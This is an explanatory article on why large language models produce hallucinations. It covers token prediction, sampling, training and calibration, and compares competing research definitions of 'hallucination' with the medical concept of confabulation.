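# Hallucination and confabulation in large language models: what the terms mean, what causes the errors, and why models give typical answers to atypical cases

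## How a language model arrives at an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Their answers are often right but occasionally contain a falsehood, written as fluently and confidently as the rest. Computer scientists mostly call such an error a hallucination, and some call it a confabulation.

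In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and the initials of Claude's fund do not match PGGB.

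A different error spread across social media in February 2026. A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a post in which all four chat assistants recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two such answers, from Gemini and DeepSeek. One called driving such a short distance inefficient, and the other gave difficulty in walking as the only reason to drive. Newer models do better on this question. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all chose driving when tested by Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one interface.

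The chatbots that invented meanings for PGGB did not know what it meant. The ones that recommended walking had all the information they needed, since the user had said the trip was to wash the car, but they failed to infer that the user had to drive it there. The same process produced both errors.

### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model has no direct access to the letters inside these tokens, which explains some odd mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It returned 2 or 3 each time, but the correct answer is 1.

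For any sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer text. The user's question (the prompt) is the start of the sequence, and the answer is its continuation. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small steps:

$$\hat{p}(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

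Here $w_i$ is the token in position $i$, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". Suppose a model gives "Polynomial" a probability of 0.2 as the first word of its expansion of PGGB, and gives "Gaussian" a probability of 0.1 as the next word after "Polynomial". The two words together have a probability of 0.02. Once "Polynomial" has been chosen, the probability of "Gaussian" is 0.1 regardless of how unlikely "Polynomial" was.

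Anyone can read these probabilities directly from an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers are available for download. Li and colleagues did so with seven such models, using a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. They added the cue "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Six models favored "walk" under all six wordings of the question, with average odds ranging from about nine to one to about a million to one. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favored "drive" by about eleven to one.

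### Sampling

The software can use either of two simple rules to turn probabilities into an answer. It can always take the most probable continuation, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

Suppose a model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the second is right. Always taking the most probable answer never produces the right one, however often the user asks, while sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities produces it one time in four. Taking the majority answer from repeated samples does not help much, because ten samples will contain, on average, six copies of the same wrong answer. If the first answer were right instead, always taking the most probable answer would succeed every time and sampling would fail four times in ten, but neither method adds any information about which answer is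 right.

Because of sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model had spread its probability across many dates.

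Some models' answers to the car-wash question vary in the same way, while others' hardly vary. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question once and then ten more times. Over the ten runs, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 chose walking five times and driving five times, GPT-5 chose driving seven times, and 33 models never chose driving. Eleven models were right on the single run, but only five were right on all ten, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a model will give it again.

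### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next.

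The procedure needs a measure of how bad a prediction was, and Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, give the standard one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[-\sum_i \log \hat{p}(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\Big]$$

The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty per text, averaged over the texts $x$. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. If it gave that token a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6.

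Nothing in this formula refers to truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a company post about research by Kalai and colleagues, notes that pretraining text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate their pattern. If the text contains a false sentence, the model lowers its penalty by predicting that sentence.

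To predict text well, a model must learn many facts. Many documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, so a model that gives "Paris" a high probability in the right places earns a lower penalty, and models seldom get capitals wrong. Errors tend to involve facts that the training text rarely mentions. From thousands of biographies, a model can learn that a date follows the words "was born on", and what such a date looks like, without learning the date for one obscure person. It will still give plausible dates a high probability there, because a date usually follows those words in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors arise even if every sentence in the training text is true.

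Horokh and Rizzo note that a model that responds "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement. But very little of what people write is "I don't know", so such a model would predict the training text very poorly, and pretraining pushes the weights away from this behavior.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. The second stage, post-training, trains the model to answer questions. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that this method also produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

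Post-training can also make "I don't know" more probable where it is the right response, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques have substantially reduced the number of hallucinations. But an assistant model still calculates probabilities for the next token and does not look up its answer in a list of verified facts.

### Stored knowledge and text in the prompt

A model's stored knowledge is what it can answer from its weights alone, without documents or a search. This knowledge is uneven, and it ends at the date when the developers stopped collecting training text. Text in the prompt is a separate and usually much more dependable source of information, as an experiment in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows.

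One test used 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted two similar scientists except for one fact that ruled one of them out. The model had to choose between the two without web search. When the prompt gave only the scientists' names with the description, DeepSeek's V3.2 chat model chose wrongly in 37.23% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a setting with little reasoning, in 23.90%. When the prompt also contained a profile of each scientist, the model only had to compare the description with the two profiles, and the error rates fell to 3.38% and 0.17%. With the profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors.

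A search tool makes use of this difference. The model produces a query, ordinary software runs the search and inserts the results into the sequence of tokens, and the model continues from there. If a web page spells out what PGGB stands for, a search could add the missing fact to that sequence. A search can't supply a fact that is on no page, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public.

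Searching the web is of little use for the car-wash question, because no fact is missing. It can even distract a model from the point, as Perplexity's Sonar, which uses web search, illustrates. In each of Wunderlich's ten repeated runs, Sonar wrote an essay about the energy used to grow food for walkers, citing studies by the US Environmental Protection Agency, and recommended walking. In the earlier single run, it had made much the same argument but recommended driving.

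### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so these steps change the probabilities of what follows. Once the text includes "the car has to be at the car wash", for example, the model is much more likely to answer "drive".

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 20 trials of each prompt. The model never chose driving when given only the car-wash question. It chose driving in 85% of trials when told to set out the situation, task, action and result in order, but in only 30% when given facts about the user instead, including the car's model and where it was parked. This is a small test of one model on one question, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The results suggest that stating the goal mattered more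 than having extra detail.

More reasoning does not always reduce errors. In the experiment with the scientists' names, Hu and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting cut Claude's error rate from 23.90% to 6.22% but raised Gemini's from 2.50% to 3.15%. A model can also include the right consideration in its written steps and still give the wrong answer. In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking.

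### Abstention and calibration

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. The chatbots that had no expansion for PGGB should have abstained. Abstaining would have been a poor response to the car-wash question, since the answer follows from what the user wrote.

An abstention such as "I don't know" is one possible continuation, and the model assigns it a probability as it does any other. The birthday prompt explicitly gave the model the option of not answering, but the model produced a date all three times. Training has to teach a model to make "I don't know" more probable when its probability is spread thinly over hundreds of dates, because this does not follow automatically from how the model calculates its predictions.

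A model's probabilities are trustworthy if the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives its answers match how often such answers are right. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Similarly, when a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 0.60, that answer is right on about six such questions in ten. The example with three candidate answers could be one of the four misses, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

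Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could lower its penalty by rescaling them. But a calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. A model with no information about someone's birthday could give each date a probability of 1/365 and be perfectly calibrated, yet any date it named would have a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The user would get a day and a month, worded just as they would be if the model had given that date a probability of 0.99.

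## What "hallucination" has been used to mean

Most people now call it a hallucination when a chatbot states a wrong birthday as plainly as a right one. Earlier, around 2000, computer vision researchers used the word for something they wanted their programs to do. Translation and summarization researchers later used it for text that strayed from its source, whether or not the text was true. All these senses are still in use, so two research teams that report hallucination rates may be counting different things.

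### From computer vision to chatbots

In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) set out to enlarge the tiny faces in surveillance footage. Their program compared each part of a blurred face with the same part of hundreds of portraits, picked the best match, and used its fine detail to predict what the blurred picture lacked. From a few images of 12 by 16 pixels it produced one of 96 by 128. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote, using the word to describe a success. The program had filled gaps with what is typical of faces, restoring eyebrows and lips for which the input held little evidence. On a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than a standard enlargement method that used no knowledge of the subject.

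In machine translation, "hallucination" came to mean a kind of error. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material", which they could provoke in many common designs of translation system. The term did not imply falsehood, since a fluent sentence on an unrelated subject might happen to be true and still be useless as a translation.

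Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used a stricter version of the same idea. They counted any part of a summary that the document did not support as a hallucination. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. One of their documents was a news article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A summary that called his likely rival, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor" contained an intrinsic hallucination, because it combined words from the article into a claim the article did not support. A summary that renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith" contained an extrinsic one, as did a summary that placed the election in 2016. The article never mentioned the year, although it was correct and the journalist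 who summarized the article for the BBC had also included it.

Trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by software and some by journalists. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. So with the systems of 2020, an unsupported statement was usually false. This becomes less likely to hold as models learn more about the world, and the pretrained systems in the study already had the highest share of true additions. Maynez and colleagues called such additions "factual hallucinations" and were willing to accept them if they made a summary better. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) kept the term as one of its labels for the names and other entities in machine-written summaries.

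The widely cited *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) then extended the term to dialogue, question answering and other tasks. It defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and it distinguished the two types differently from Maynez and colleagues. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the first Ebola vaccine's approval to 2021 but the article dates it to 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The claim about Khan, which is intrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition, is therefore extrinsic under the survey's unless the article contradicts it.

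The survey also noted that researchers working on question answering mostly treated world knowledge as the source. Under that definition, an unfaithful statement is a false one. Chatbots made this the usual case, because most people ask them questions without supplying a document. OpenAI's post on the subject accordingly defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", and describes a model answering confidently. In the accompanying paper, Kalai and colleagues add that the error has little in common with human hallucination, which is perceptual.

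### Faithfulness errors and factual errors

Two narrower terms distinguish the older meaning from the newer one. A faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts or goes beyond the text or image the model received. A factual error is a statement that is false about the world, regardless of what the model received.

A statement can be a faithfulness error, a factual error, both or neither. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user who asks where the Games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is a faithfulness error, although the Games did take place there. "Mars" is faithful to the document but factually wrong, and "Cape Town" would be both a faithfulness error and a factual error.

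The meanings that chatbots invented for PGGB were only factual errors, because the chatbots had no document to contradict. DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" was both a factual error and a contradiction of the text it was given. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI class it as an intrinsic hallucination because the word is in the prompt.

"Hallucination" can be used for both, to mean any false or unsupported statement that a model makes without expressing doubt. This definition is good enough for conversation, but a researcher who wants to count hallucinations has to decide what makes a statement false or unsupported.

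### A definition with a stated reference

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that the existing definitions share one structure and differ in what they check a statement against. They first posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Their definition has four ingredients:

- The reference world, $W$, is whatever settles the truth for the task. It could be a document, a database, a position in a chess game or the real world.
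- The view, $V$, is the part of that world which the model can see when it answers.
- The conflict policy, $P$, determines which source wins when sources disagree.
- The claims, $C(y)$, are the separate assertions that a user can observe in the model's output $y$.

Given an input $x$, the reference world and the policy together make each claim $c$ true, false or unknown, which the paper writes as $T_{W,P}(x,c)$. The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false:

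$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{ such that } \ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

The paper opens with a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. If the policy is that the passage overrides outside knowledge, the claim that he has no address is false, and the answer is a hallucination. If the real world overrides the passage, the same claim is true, and there is no hallucination. The verdicts are reversed if the model answers "221B Baker Street". Liu and colleagues point out that summarization researchers would tend to assume the first policy and question-answering researchers the second, often without writing it down.

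Unlike the other ingredients, the view does not affect whether an answer counts as a hallucination. In another of the paper's examples, a model with no documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won, so the answer is a hallucination even though nothing in the model's view would have corrected it. The view matters for the remedy, since a search tool works by enlarging it.

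The "unknown" category narrows the definition of hallucination. In one example, a model's answer names the capital of Freedonia, an imaginary country in a Marx Brothers film, and gives its population as two million. A retrieved document states that the country is fictional and has no real capital, so the claim about the capital is false. The document doesn't mention the population, so that claim is unknown. If the model had made up only the population, its answer would not have counted as a hallucination.

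Liu and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from other failures. If a software agent reports clicking a "Submit" button on a page that has none, its representation of the page is wrong, and it has hallucinated. If it represents the page correctly but chooses a bad action, it has made a planning error. The car-wash question shows how hard it can be to tell which error a model has made from its answer alone. A model that recommends walking may have failed to represent the fact that the car must come along, or it may have represented that fact and planned badly.

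A third failure on their list is the incentive error, in which a model may register that it is uncertain but has been trained to sound confident anyway. The paper's prose excludes incentive errors from hallucination, but its formula depends only on what the user can observe, so a confident false answer counts as a hallucination whatever happened inside the model. The formula is more practical, since the people who label outputs usually have only that information.

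### Definitions tied to the training data

Bang and colleagues compare a model's output with its training data and its input, rather than with the state of the world. They call output that is inconsistent with the training data an extrinsic hallucination, and output that is inconsistent with the input an intrinsic one. Suppose that after the Paris Games, a user asks a model whose training data ended in September 2023 where the most recent Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong, but it matches the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination. They do call it a hallucination when a model describes the "unique collections" of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

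One reason for this is that the truth about the world can be hard to establish and is sometimes controversial, whereas the training data and the input are fixed. The other is that the remedies differ, because declining to answer when it lacks knowledge makes a model hallucinate less but doesn't add to its knowledge.

A drawback of this definition is that a model can repeat a popular myth without hallucinating, provided the myth appears in its training data. The definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect that data. The HalluLens tests work around this by assuming that the data includes Wikipedia, and by asking about invented things that no training data could describe.

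Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, also define a hallucination as a claim that the training data does not support, and they say explicitly that such a claim can be true. They were studying differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Since they wanted to know what a model had learned from new documents, a fact it got right by chance was of no use to them.

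Their results show how much the choice of reference can matter. Graduate students judged whether each claim in AI-written encyclopedia articles was true and whether the original article supported it. Among the less accurate articles, the average score for truth was nearly the same after ordinary training (0.18) and private training (0.17), but the average score for support fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The sample was small, with 15 topics in this group, but measuring truth alone would have missed the drop in support.

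*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (May 2026) addresses this problem by using both kinds of test. It combines the three HalluLens tasks on extrinsic hallucination with RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the words that the supplied documents do not support.

### Six hard cases

The definitions agree that the bookstore is a hallucination, or would if someone had asked for a summary. They come apart on less ordinary cases:

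- A model with no information about a person's birthday names the right date by luck.
- A model gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games.
- A model gets the product of two seven-digit numbers slightly wrong.
- A user asks for a story about a dragon in Paris, and the model writes one.
- A summary adds the correct year of an election, which the article left out.
- A model suggests a wrong birthday but adds that it is unsure.

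Some of the verdicts below come from the works themselves, and the rest follow from their wording.

| Is it a hallucination? | Maynez and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Ramesh and colleagues | OpenAI | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky true guess | No source to check | Yes | Yes | No | No, if the real world is the reference |
| Outdated fact | No source to check | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the reference is up to date |
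| Slip in arithmetic | No source to check | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requested fiction | Yes, but the task calls for it | Unclear | Unclear | No | No, if the story is the reference |
| True addition to a summary | Yes | Yes | No, if the training data supports it | No | Depends on the policy |
| False answer marked as uncertain | No source to check | Unclear | Unclear | No | Usually not covered |

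Whether a lucky guess counts as a hallucination makes little difference for birthdays. If a model guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers, it will be right about once, so OpenAI's definition gives about 364 hallucinations and that of Ramesh and colleagues gives 365. But if the model guesses the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, about half will be right, so its hallucination rate is about 50% under OpenAI's definition and 100% under the other. Users care about the false answers, but a study of why models guess should count the lucky ones too.

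Definitions tied to training data don't handle arithmetic well. When a model multiplies two large numbers, the training data probably contains neither the wrong product nor the right one, so on a literal reading even a correct answer would be a hallucination. The obvious fix is to count whatever follows from the training data as supported. Maynez and colleagues did this for documents by not counting anything a reader can infer from the article as a hallucination.

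Maynez and colleagues remark that open-ended writing, which includes fiction, "requires the model to hallucinate text", a use close to the favorable sense of the word in computer vision. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) permits additions in creative work as long as they fit general world knowledge and introduce no false facts. Taken strictly, that rule would exclude a dragon from a story. The approach of Liu and colleagues works better for fiction because the story can be its own reference world. A dragon is then acceptable, but the model has hallucinated if the dragon dies in one chapter and is alive in the next without explanation.

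Whether the election year is a hallucination depends on how claims the article omits are treated. The year is a hallucination if the article is assumed to be complete, since anything it omits is then false, but not if omitted claims are treated as unknown. Bang and colleagues would call the year an intrinsic hallucination because the input does not support it, while for Ji and colleagues it is a standard example of an extrinsic one.

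Only OpenAI and Liu et al. give expressions of doubt a clear role. Liu et al. treat "X is likely true" as a different claim from "X is true", and as too vague to test. "X is 70% likely" can be tested, but only by checking the model's calibration over many such statements.

### The complaint that the word covers every mistake

Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking claims online, argues that the term "hallucination" "has become nearly worthless in the LLM discourse" (quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate it?*). He says the term first meant material that a model made up out of nothing, but people then began using it for any error or imperfect summary. His example is a common piece of misinformation about a photograph, which Google's AI search usually handled correctly but occasionally repeated. The wrong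 answers correctly summarized web pages that contained the misinformation, so he does not consider them hallucinations.

Some formal work supports the complaint. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents a definition from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*, in which every question has exactly one correct output and a model hallucinates if it ever produces anything else. A wrong sum qualifies, and so does "I don't know" wherever the correct output is something different. The earlier paper proves that no computable model can avoid hallucination in this sense, by constructing a set of correct answers chosen to differ from the model's own. No model can therefore be right about everything, but the proof doesn't show that plausible falsehoods, which OpenAI calls hallucinations, are inevitable, because a model that always abstains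 never states any.

Liu and colleagues accept that the word is overloaded but think it is too well established to ban. They propose that each study state its reference world, the model's view of that world and the conflict policy. This would clarify disagreements like one that Willison described in December 2024. Google's AI overview gave a plot and release date for *Encanto 2: A New Generation*, a film that did not exist. The details came from a wiki for fans' invented sequels. Willison called this a hallucination, but readers objected that the model had faithfully summarized the search results. Both were right, because the readers were judging the answer against the retrieved pages and Willison was judging it against the real world. He conceded their point about the model but maintained that Google's system as a whole had made a false statement.

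Stating the reference settles that argument, but some questions have no obvious reference. No database contains everything a user might ask about, so Liu and colleagues suggest using a bounded and dated source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. A developer who then reports 40% fewer hallucinations has shown that the model contradicts the snapshot less often, but not that it makes fewer mistakes about matters the snapshot leaves out.

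## "Confabulation" in medicine and in AI

Some critics of the word "hallucination" want to replace it with "confabulation", which doctors have used since about 1900 for false memories that a patient believes. Its supporters in AI consider it more accurate because it doesn't imply seeing or hearing. But Berlyne (1972), in *Confabulation*, counted it among the psychiatric terms that are "widely employed, poorly defined and variously interpreted".

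### False memories told in good faith

In the late 19th century, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff observed that many alcoholic patients with memory loss gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened. Later doctors called these accounts confabulations. Berlyne defined confabulation as a false memory in a fully conscious person whose amnesia has a physical cause. Other definitions are looser, but in most of them the patient doesn't mean to deceive anyone and doesn't know the account is false. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch called confabulation an "honest lie" (quoted in Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011, *Confabulations (I)*).

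The neurologist Schnider (2003) describes a 58-year-old woman hospitalized after a brain aneurysm burst. She was convinced that she was at home and had to feed her baby, who was by then over 30 years old. Another patient believed he was in Bordeaux when he was in Bern. He admitted that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

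Most confabulations sound reasonable. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) quote a 67-year-old woman explaining how her illness began. She said her throat was so sore that she couldn't swallow or go to school, and that her mother called the doctor. Only her age shows that the story is false. Less than 5% of the confabulations these researchers had collected were bizarre or fantastic. A chatbot's false answers are also hard to spot because they sound reasonable.

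### Provoked and spontaneous forms

In 1987 the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman divided confabulations into two kinds, provoked and spontaneous. Patients produce provoked confabulations in response to questions or memory tests, and these resemble the mistakes healthy people make when their memory is weak. Spontaneous confabulations, which occur without prompting, are less common, and Kopelman attributed them to frontal brain damage on top of amnesia.

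Schnider later proposed four kinds:

- Intrusions are false items in a memory test, such as extra words when a patient recalls a list.
- Momentary confabulations are false statements in conversation, usually in answer to a question.
- Behaviorally spontaneous confabulations are ones that patients act on, for example by leaving the hospital for an imaginary business meeting. These patients are also confused about where they are or what the date is.
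- Fantastic confabulations have no basis in reality.

Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, looked for all four forms in 29 patients with amnesia. One man claimed to be a spy and described a helicopter full of armed soldiers landing in his garden. He gave more confabulated answers to questions than anyone else in the study, but had only one intrusion when he recalled a word list. Across the group, the number of intrusions poorly predicted the other forms, which suggests that "confabulation" covers several disorders with different causes. A chatbot's false answers most resemble momentary confabulations, because they are replies to a prompt.

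### Filling a gap is only one theory

People who apply "confabulation" to AI often have gap-filling in mind. One computer science definition, for example, describes a language model that "seemingly fills gaps" in its information with plausible words. According to an old medical theory, patients confabulate for a similar reason: they notice or unconsciously sense that a memory is missing, and invent something to avoid embarrassment.

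*Stranger than Fiction*, an article on confabulation in everyday life, describes Henry, a man with brain damage who correctly says that he is married and has four children. He also says he has been married for four months, although it has been 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. The article describes him as filling the gaps in his knowledge of his past with whatever is plausible given the rest of what he knows.

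The historian of psychiatry Berríos points out a problem with saying that patients confabulate in order to cover a gap. If they are aware of this purpose, they are hardly different from liars, and if they are unaware of it, it's unclear in what sense they have a purpose at all.

The theory also predicts that patients who tend to fill gaps will answer questions about things that do not exist, since everyone has a gap there. Schnider and his colleagues tested this by asking patients questions such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a waterknube?" Patients with spontaneous confabulations were no more likely to answer than amnesic patients who did not confabulate.

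Nahum and colleagues gave 25 patients 15 questions of this kind. Only five patients invented any answers, which is the error a chatbot makes when it describes Bang and colleagues' nonexistent bookstore. Among the 15 patients who also took a general test of confabulation, those who explained more of the nonexistent things tended to confabulate more (a correlation of 0.69), which favors the theory. But only four of those 15 explained any, so the result depends on very few people.

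Schnider's own theory is that the brain normally suppresses memories that don't apply to the present, and that some patients have lost this filter. He bases it on a test with two rounds. In the first, patients look through a long series of pictures and point out any that repeat. An hour later they go through the same pictures in a different order and point out only those that repeat within the new round. Every picture now looks familiar, so they must judge whether the familiarity comes from this round or the last one. All the patients with spontaneous confabulations did markedly worse in the second round. Their false alarms rose more than those of any healthy participant or any amnesic patient who did not confabulate.

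On this theory, the patient who wants to feed her baby is treating an old memory as current. Nahum and colleagues found the same failure in another task, where patients predicted which of two faces would have a black dot on its nose. When the dot did not appear on the expected face, they were supposed to switch to the other. Patients who acted on their confabulations stuck with the old face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other patients. But Schnider's filter does not explain every form of confabulation. Momentary confabulations, the kind most like a chatbot's errors, had no single cause in this study.

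### Habits confabulation

When asked what they did yesterday, hospital patients who confabulate often say that they went to work or had dinner at home "as usual". Gianfranco Dalla Barba, Valentina La Corte and their colleagues call this habits confabulation. Patients report something they do regularly, or used to do, as if it had happened on that specific day. They can also make this error about the future. One hospitalized patient who used a wheelchair said that he would go to work the next day.

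In *Confabulation in Alzheimer's disease and amnesia*, La Corte, Serra and colleagues (2010) measured how common such answers are. They questioned 10 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease and 8 confabulating patients with amnesia from various causes, and collected 424 confabulations. Habits accounted for 42% of the Alzheimer's group's confabulations and 62% of the amnesia group's.

Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016), in *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, found a lower share. They asked 165 questions of 13 amnesic patients who confabulated severely, and repeated the questions about a year later on average. The patients produced 471 confabulations the first time and 396 the second. Habits were the most common type both times, at 37% and 36%. Most of the rest fell into three types of roughly equal size: true events moved to the wrong time or place, plausible inventions with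 no recognizable source, and mix-ups between events or people.

In the second session, patients confabulated again on 45% of the questions that had led them to confabulate in the first, and 73% of these repeated confabulations were of the same type as before. The errors were therefore not random. The habits category also included general knowledge, so raters used it when a patient answered a question about public affairs with some other, well-known public event.

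Dalla Barba and La Corte attribute habits confabulation to a confusion between repeated events and unique ones. Their group tested this in a 2014 experiment, and the Paris Brain Institute's *Confabulators* (2014) describes the design. Participants saw some pictures once and others four times, then judged whether they had seen each picture once, several times or never. Confabulating patients mistook repeated pictures for ones they had seen only once, while amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not make this mistake. Patients who made it more often also produced more habits confabulations. Other researchers have described a similar patient, who recalled routines in place of specific events, but attributed this to a failure of executive control, the brain's ability to plan and check its own work.

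This is the clinical form of confabulation closest to the car-wash error. A patient asked about one particular day describes a usual day, and a model asked about one particular 50-meter trip gives the advice that suits most 50-meter trips. Both answers would be right in the typical case.

The comparison has limits, though. The patient can't retrieve the memory of yesterday, whereas the model had been given the purpose of the trip, which was to wash the car. A patient's habits come from one life, while a model learns what is usual from text by millions of people. Patients also confabulate mostly about themselves, whereas many chatbot errors are about general knowledge. Of the 19 patients who answered Dalla Barba's questionnaire in the study by Nahum and colleagues, 18 confabulated about their own experiences or present situation, and 5 about general knowledge.

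### The case for changing the word

The argument for "confabulation" has four premises:

1. A hallucination is a false perception.
2. A language model does not perceive anything in the relevant sense.
3. Its errors are false statements made without intent to deceive.
4. In medicine, a false account given without intent to deceive is a confabulation.

The conclusion is that "confabulation" describes these errors better than "hallucination" does.

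The first premise is standard in medicine, where a hallucination is an experience such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. For the second, *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) cites a 2023 article by Smith, Greaves and Panch, who argue that anyone who says a language model hallucinates must also believe that the model perceives. Their argument is convincing for a model that receives only text. It's less clear for a model that is given a photograph and describes a dog that isn't in it, since that error at least resembles a false perception.

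The third premise depends on whether a model can detect that a statement is false while making it. This also affects whether words like "guess", "lie" and "bullshit" fit. But a model can give a false birthday without any wish to mislead, since pretraining alone can produce that error.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because in medicine many false statements made in good faith are simply mistakes. When Dalla Barba and colleagues scored their patients' answers, they counted a wrong day of the month as a confabulation only if it was off by more than 10 days, and a wrong year only if it was off by more than five. For most other questions, the raters counted minor distortions as errors and major discrepancies as confabulations, a decision the researchers admit was partly arbitrary. By that standard, many errors that people call hallucinations would not be confabulations either. Berberette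 and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT answering "12" when asked for two times the derivative of $3x^2$. The right answer is $12x$, and a student who wrote "12" would have made a calculus mistake.

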